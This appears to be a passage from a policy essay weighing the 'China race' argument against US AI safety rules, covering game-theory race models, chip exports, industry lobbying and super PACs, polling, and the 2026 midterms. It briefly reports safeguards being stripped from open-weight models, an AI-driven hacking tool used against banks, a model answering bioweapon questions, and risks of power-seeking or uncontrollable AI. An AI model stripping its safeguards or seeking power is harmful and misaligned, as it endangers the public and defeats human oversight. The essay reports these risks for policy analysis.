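New abilities have spread quickly. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, concludes that American models no longer have a safe six-month lead over Chinese ones in areas such as cybersecurity.

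Five months is not much less than six, so this hardly changes the size of the lead. The worrying difference is that anyone can download Z.ai's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, whereas Anthropic could choose who got Mythos. The committee also describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

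A supporter of speed can reply that five months is long enough to find and repair the weaknesses in American software before criminals get the same tool. That head start for defenders is a real benefit of being first, but it is much less than the lasting power described in the stakes premise, and it exists only if the developer holds the model back during the repairs.

A faster American pace may also speed up China's progress. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models, so part of each American advance soon reaches China through distillation. Theft would transfer even more. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, thinks the race is also making Washington careless. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, he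 objects to opening national laboratory data to private AI companies, which he thinks protect their secrets much less well than the laboratories do.

Abiri argues that a country that deregulates endangers itself first. In the near term, it leaves itself open to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, without checks such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, AI could help fairly small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, a country that rushes may deploy systems it cannot control. These dangers are good reasons to keep the rules that address them, but not to keep every AI rule. Congress could drop a law on biased hiring software, for example, without making the country less secure in any of these ways.

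Rendall and colleagues also warn of war. Governments can count a rival's missiles but have no reliable way to measure its AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Governments might also hand more military decisions to machines to save time. The paper acknowledges that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction and so see no reason to fight over it. It also raises the risk of losing control of AI, citing a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

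### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a very simple model to explain why developers who fear a disaster might still take risks that make one likely. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

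Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both start at total safety, a team that cuts its precautions by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth nearly 1, so it gains about 0.01. In exchange it accepts a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. Cutting therefore pays, and both teams cut. As precautions fall, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI may fail. At s = 0.5 the gain and the cost are equal, both teams stop cutting, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The general rule when nobody knows any capabilities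 is

s = µ / (e × n)

or total safety if that figure exceeds 1.

The table uses the paper's formulas, with µ = 1 throughout, to show how the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
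| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams raises the risk because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by gambling. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. Risk also rises when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut precautions. The model therefore implies that speeches about how bad a Chinese victory would be and how close it is add to the danger, even if they are accurate.

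Congress can bind only American developers. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through that case, but their assumptions make it easy to calculate. Suppose that one of the two teams is American and the other Chinese, that a law holds the American team to total safety while the Chinese team stays at a safety level of 0.5, and that e and µ are still 1. On those numbers the China argument is a good one, because the American chance of winning drops from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

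But a Chinese team that knew about the law would have less need to take risks, and its best choice would be to raise its own precautions to about 0.82. The American team would then win a third of the time, always safely, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 12 percent. An American team with an enmity of 1 cares only about winning with an AI that works, and the law would raise its chance of that from 25 to 33 percent. So the case against a one-sided rule depends heavily on whether the rival would use its advantage to be more careful or carry on as before.

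The model is highly simplified. Each team makes a single choice, no team copies another, and every precaution slows a team down, so the model excludes safety plans that cause no delay. The teams also ignore harm to anyone outside the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed as they go. Both risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced firm's AI exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the leader has reason to pause until the threshold catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

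They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong's about information. When firms can hide what they have built, restraint is harder to sustain, because one firm can build a lead before the other notices and responds. The teams in Armstrong's model cannot respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Governments can respond, which makes the newer result a better guide for Congress and favors rules that make companies disclose their most capable internal models. However, the firms in the newer model know how great the danger is. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on it, and at least one major Chinese think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

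Gan's model suggests that a rule's effect on risk may depend heavily on which labs it covers. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are not predictions. They are more useful for comparing rules. When only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only partway, and the risk falls much less. A federal law would fall between the two cases, because it would end the race among American labs but not the race with Chinese ones.

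### Is China racing for the same thing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that there is a single race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors probably believe the story, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

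Graylin, who worked in China for nearly two decades, says that Beijing wants to put good-enough AI into as much of the economy as possible. He points to the government's AI Plus plan, which he says aims to bring AI into 70 percent of industry within four or five years and 90 percent within about ten. One or two Chinese labs may be pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, but he considers them a minority. He also puts China's annual spending on AI at $50 billion to $80 billion, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States. That gap would be surprising if Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world.

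President Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 support both readings. Xi stressed practical applications and warned of unprecedented risks, which fits Graylin's account. But he also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software and spoke of gaining a head start.

Those who think Beijing is racing have other evidence. The Chinese government's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, a date that Ted Cruz and OpenAI have both cited. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has called AGI the company's primary objective. Aschenbrenner expected China to put up "a very serious fight", though he was writing about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilized for the race.

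The two sides are partly answering different questions. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is good evidence that it is competing, but it doesn't show that Beijing is seeking a superintelligence with which to dominate everyone else. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects only the claim that Beijing has that goal, and the stakes premise doesn't strictly require it. A country that keeps within a few months of the leader for commercial reasons could still develop very powerful AI, and might then find military uses for it.

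China's aims matter more when Congress considers whether China would match American restraint. A government mainly interested in using AI in factories and hospitals has less reason to exploit an American pause than one trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China's aims could change, because it may feel forced to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

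### Adoption, power and chips

If the contest is about using AI, the speed of the best model is only one part of it. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate that worldwide adoption would decide the race. He also pointed out that only about 4.5 percent of the world's people live in the United States, Lima-Strong reports. Cruz agreed in part, saying in his opening statement that dominance depended on "innovation and adoption".

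Dorsey cites census data showing that only about 10 percent of American businesses had adopted AI by late 2025. A safety test for frontier models would do little to change that figure.

The witnesses spent much of their time on physical shortages. All four agreed that the country needed far more electricity. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave asked for faster permits and grid connections, and for predictable rules. Lisa Su of AMD wanted more chip manufacturing in the United States and simple export rules. She warned that countries unable to get American technology would buy whatever was available, including from China.

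These shortages can delay a developer much longer than a safety report would. Graylin estimates that a data center using one gigawatt of power now costs $45 billion to $50 billion, up from $10 billion to $12 billion two or three years ago. A member of Congress concerned mainly with the pace of American AI would therefore do better to address the shortages first than to start with a rule on publishing safety plans. The rule could still harm companies if it is badly written, but removing it may gain very little while the power shortage lasts.

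### Chinese models inside American companies

Two Republican committee chairs found that China was already winning part of the contest for adoption inside the United States. John Moolenaar of Michigan chairs the House select committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York chairs the Homeland Security Committee. On November 20, 2026, they published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

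IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company has paid any Chinese developer. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months.

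The chairs found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly argues that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

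The chairs compare this with Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs argue that AI will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. They also warn that licenses are getting stricter for large commercial users, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

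The comparison fits hidden flaws better than dependence. If Beijing cut off access, Airbnb could keep running any model it had already downloaded and would lose only future versions. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

These findings give little support to the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the race. Airbnb chose Qwen because it wanted a cheap model it could alter, and the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. It was not responding to a California law that had delayed an American model. Regulation could still matter for open-weight models. A developer cannot recall one after releasing it, so a strict test or heavy liability might discourage American companies from publishing them and leave more of the market to China. Members who want an American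 alternative to Qwen have a good reason to check how a bill treats open-weight releases.

The chairs themselves want more rules in some areas. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, but also a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They treat competition with China as a reason to find out what is in American software, even if that creates more work for the companies that use it.

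### Selling chips to a rival

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Three days later he signed an executive order against state AI laws, citing the need to win the AI race. Critics see a contradiction, because advanced chips help a rival train better models, and a government that thinks a few months could be decisive should be very reluctant to sell them. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

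The charge applies to the administration and to anyone else who supports both policies, but not to members of Congress who oppose both safety rules and chip sales. It also doesn't apply to Cruz's complaint about the Biden administration's chip rule at the 2025 hearing, because that complaint concerned sales to other countries that might otherwise buy from China.

Supporters of the sales reply that if Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's chips and software, Chinese chipmakers will lose customers and China will stay dependent on American technology, which gives the United States leverage. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea behind selling China an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press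 release for the House chairs' investigation, accuses Beijing of using the same strategy on American companies.

Graylin's experience supports part of the reply. He recalls that after the United States restricted chip sales, Chinese officials called his friends in the semiconductor business to offer money and customers, and new rules required data centers to buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers. He adds that a Chinese food delivery company recently trained a very large model entirely on Huawei chips.

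But chip sales can keep China dependent only if China buys the chips. According to Graylin, China turned down the H200, although it was probably about twice as good as anything Huawei was making, because the government cared more about building up its own chipmakers. He takes this as proof that China is not racing to AGI, but China could equally be preparing for a long race in which it expects Washington to cut off supplies again. Either way, the sales can no longer do much to keep China dependent.

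Graylin roughly guesses that the chips would have sped China up by one to three months, about as long as the government's voluntary tests or Amodei's proposed wait would take. An official who thinks testing American models isn't worth that much delay needs to explain why selling chips to China was worth giving it a similar amount of time.

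## Who promotes the argument and whom it persuades

AI companies agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they want different things from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent the White House advice on its AI Action Plan, a policy statement that President Trump had ordered earlier that year.

### Three companies' advice to the White House

OpenAI (2025) made the fullest use of the China argument. It listed four "strategic advantages" for China, including the ability to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", because, it argued, state laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with Chinese ones. This is a better version of the asymmetry premise than most speakers in Congress have offered, because it holds however strictly Beijing regulates its own companies. But the size of China's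 advantage depends on how much the state laws burden American companies. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills and did not estimate how much time companies would lose to any of them. Its example of a rule on frontier model security was SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules on frontier models if they chose to work with the federal government on testing and national security. The federal arrangement would be "purely voluntary", so a company that joined would replace binding state duties with optional federal ones. Fortune (2025) noted that Sam Altman had often asked for regulation before this.

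OpenAI used its strongest language about China when writing about copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers can train on copyrighted work and American ones cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". It added that restricting American companies would do little to protect creators, since Chinese developers would use the same material anyway. Here OpenAI at least tries to support the net benefit premise, which speakers usually skip, but its argument is incomplete because American developers who had to pay for training data would still be paying copyright holders.

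Google also asked for preemption, but didn't base its case on China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company asked the federal government to override "a chaotic patchwork of state laws" on frontier AI because fragmented rules would slow development. It warned that the American lead "is not assured", but named China only in a passage on patents, where it argued that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to block American companies.

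Anthropic (2025) used China as an argument for more government action. It wanted tighter export controls on chips, which it said would "slow adversarial development of powerful AI", and more money to enforce them. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic". In its own tests, DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic wrote that if the evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It did not mention state laws or preemption.

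The companies also disagreed about a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports to most countries. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, complained that the rule burdened American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's structure but move more countries into the most favored group, while Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule. Each company could describe its own position as the one that would keep America ahead.

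### The campaign for a single national rulebook

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network started with about $100 million and wants light regulation and one national AI rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, and reports that this camp believes regulation protects established companies and helps China.

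That October the network gained a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, to run issue ads favoring federal rules over state ones. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that such a nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

The nonprofit Build American AI then took its message about China to TikTok and Instagram. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, an essay about the campaign and WIRED's inquiries about it. The nonprofit's brief included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which also draws on WIRED's reporting, says the suggested topics included data privacy and national security.

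These themes all belong to the stakes premise. A viewer who believed them would want American AI to win but would not yet have a reason to oppose a safety test. The agency looked for creators with left-of-center audiences, which suggests that the sponsors thought those viewers most needed persuading. Viewers would not learn who had paid for the video, so they could not take the sponsor's interest into account.

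### Money for safety rules

Groups that want stricter rules reported more election spending than the industry's groups did. Gage counts $44.4 million from safety and populist super PACs by November 6, 2026, and $27.9 million from pro-industry ones. Stan reports that Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, put the combined total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PAC figures leave out nonprofits such as Build American AI, so nobody outside these groups knows the full amount on either side.

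The largest safety network is Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic. Its leader is Brad Carson, the former congressman who criticized the House preemption drafts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, announced $4 million in spending and $1.65 million in new donations that week.

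Meanwhile, Leading the Future was losing donors. Hashim and Irwin report that it raised nothing in the third quarter, that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and that the investor Ron Conway regretted giving. They blame the group's politics as well as its tactics, and think overriding state laws with no equivalent federal standard had become untenable. Their newsletter, Transformer, openly favors regulation, but the fundraising figures come from federal filings.

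The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. In a complaint, a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

An argument can be right even if the speaker stands to gain from it. If a state law would delay American developers by three months, it would do so no matter who paid for the advertisement against it. The speaker's interest matters when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can read China's regulations or test a Chinese model, but only OpenAI knows how many hours its staff spend on state compliance, and it has a reason to report a high number. Congress should therefore be most reluctant to take a company's word, without figures, for the premise that regulation slows American developers.

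The same caution applies to Anthropic. Chip controls hurt its Chinese rivals, and it has no chip sales to lose. Rules it already follows would also bind its competitors. Its claim that SB 53 merely formalized existing practice needs checking as much as OpenAI's claim that state laws are burdensome.

In September 2026, company leaders called for a slowdown, which appears to go against their own interests and so deserves more weight. People who suspect regulatory capture doubt that it goes against their interests, since a slowdown might also hold back competitors that trail them.

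### What the polls ask

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to be regulated and developed more slowly. Pollsters less often frame the choice as members of Congress do, between safety and losing to China.

The AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 listed competing with China as one of several goals for the government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) report the results.

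| What AP-NORC asked US adults | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Government should keep AI under human control | About 80% call this extremely or very important |
| Government should protect workers | About 80% |
| Government should promote technological innovation | About half |
| Government should compete with China | Slightly under half |

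Respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to choose between them. If 80 percent rate human control highly and 47 percent rate competing with China highly, at least 27 percent must rate both highly, because the two figures add up to 127 percent. The China argument poses a dilemma for these people, and the poll does not show which goal they would choose. At least 33 percent of adults must rate control highly but not competition with China, and a warning about Beijing is unlikely to sway them much.

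Trump made the argument bluntly that September, writing that only China was happy about opposition to AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, think this is bad politics. They cite a poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how the president was handling AI. Both numbers are bad for Trump, but neither measures whether the China argument persuades people. A person can fear AI and fear Chinese AI more, and many people who disapprove of a president disapprove of nearly everything the president does.

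### Whether hearing it changes minds

None of these polls directly tests how the China argument affects support for regulation. Measuring that effect would take an experiment in which researchers randomly chose some respondents to read that a safety rule might let China catch up, then compared their support for the rule with that of the other respondents.

Such an experiment needs a large sample. With 500 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, a gap of up to 6 percentage points could easily be chance. With 2,000 in each, that falls to about 3 points. Even a clear effect would probably overstate the argument's power in politics, where voters also hear from the other side. Adding a third group that read both the warning and a reply, such as the fact that China tests its own chatbots before release, would give a fairer estimate of that power.

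The evidence about politicians is better but still indirect. Trump cited the American lead when he cancelled his first testing order in May 2026, so the argument probably influenced him somewhat. The argument was not enough to hold Senate Republicans together in the 99 to 1 vote of July 2025, when conservatives who accepted that there was a race still objected to suspending state laws.

### The November 2026 midterms

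Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) calls it the party's best result since Watergate by some metrics. The swing makes it very hard to tell what effect the AI money had.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname referred to data centers that use a lot of power, not to safety rules or China. Stan also cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. If Republicans backed by the safety side also lost, party is a simpler explanation for the losses than AI policy.

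Tomorrow Together opposed six of the industry's allies and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all eleven lost, Gage reports. But AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). If each of the eleven targets was already 90 percent likely to lose, all of them would lose about 31 percent of the time even if the advertising had no effect, and more often if a national swing moved the races together.

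Win rates overstate a group's influence when it supports safe candidates. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine losses in the twelve competitive races called by November 4, but that figure covers both industries, and crypto groups did most of the spending.

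The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future, an industry group, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public First, a safety group, spent about $15 million supporting him, which was its largest investment. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

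Polls differed on how much voters cared about AI, depending on the question. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as major or crucial to their choice, though *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters said this of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a New York Times/Siena poll in October asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, less than half a percent chose AI or data centers. The two results are compatible, since many voters can consider an issue important without ranking it first.

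Voters have decided one AI question directly, siding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Supporters of the data centers could argue that the country needs computing power to stay ahead of China, but voters may have heard that argument and cared more about their electricity bills, or may never have heard it. A vote on a local data center is also weak evidence of how voters view testing AI models or overriding state law.

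The election's greater effect may be to make lawmakers less afraid of industry political groups. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the groups' losses have weakened that leverage. The same could happen to Leading the Future, which finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
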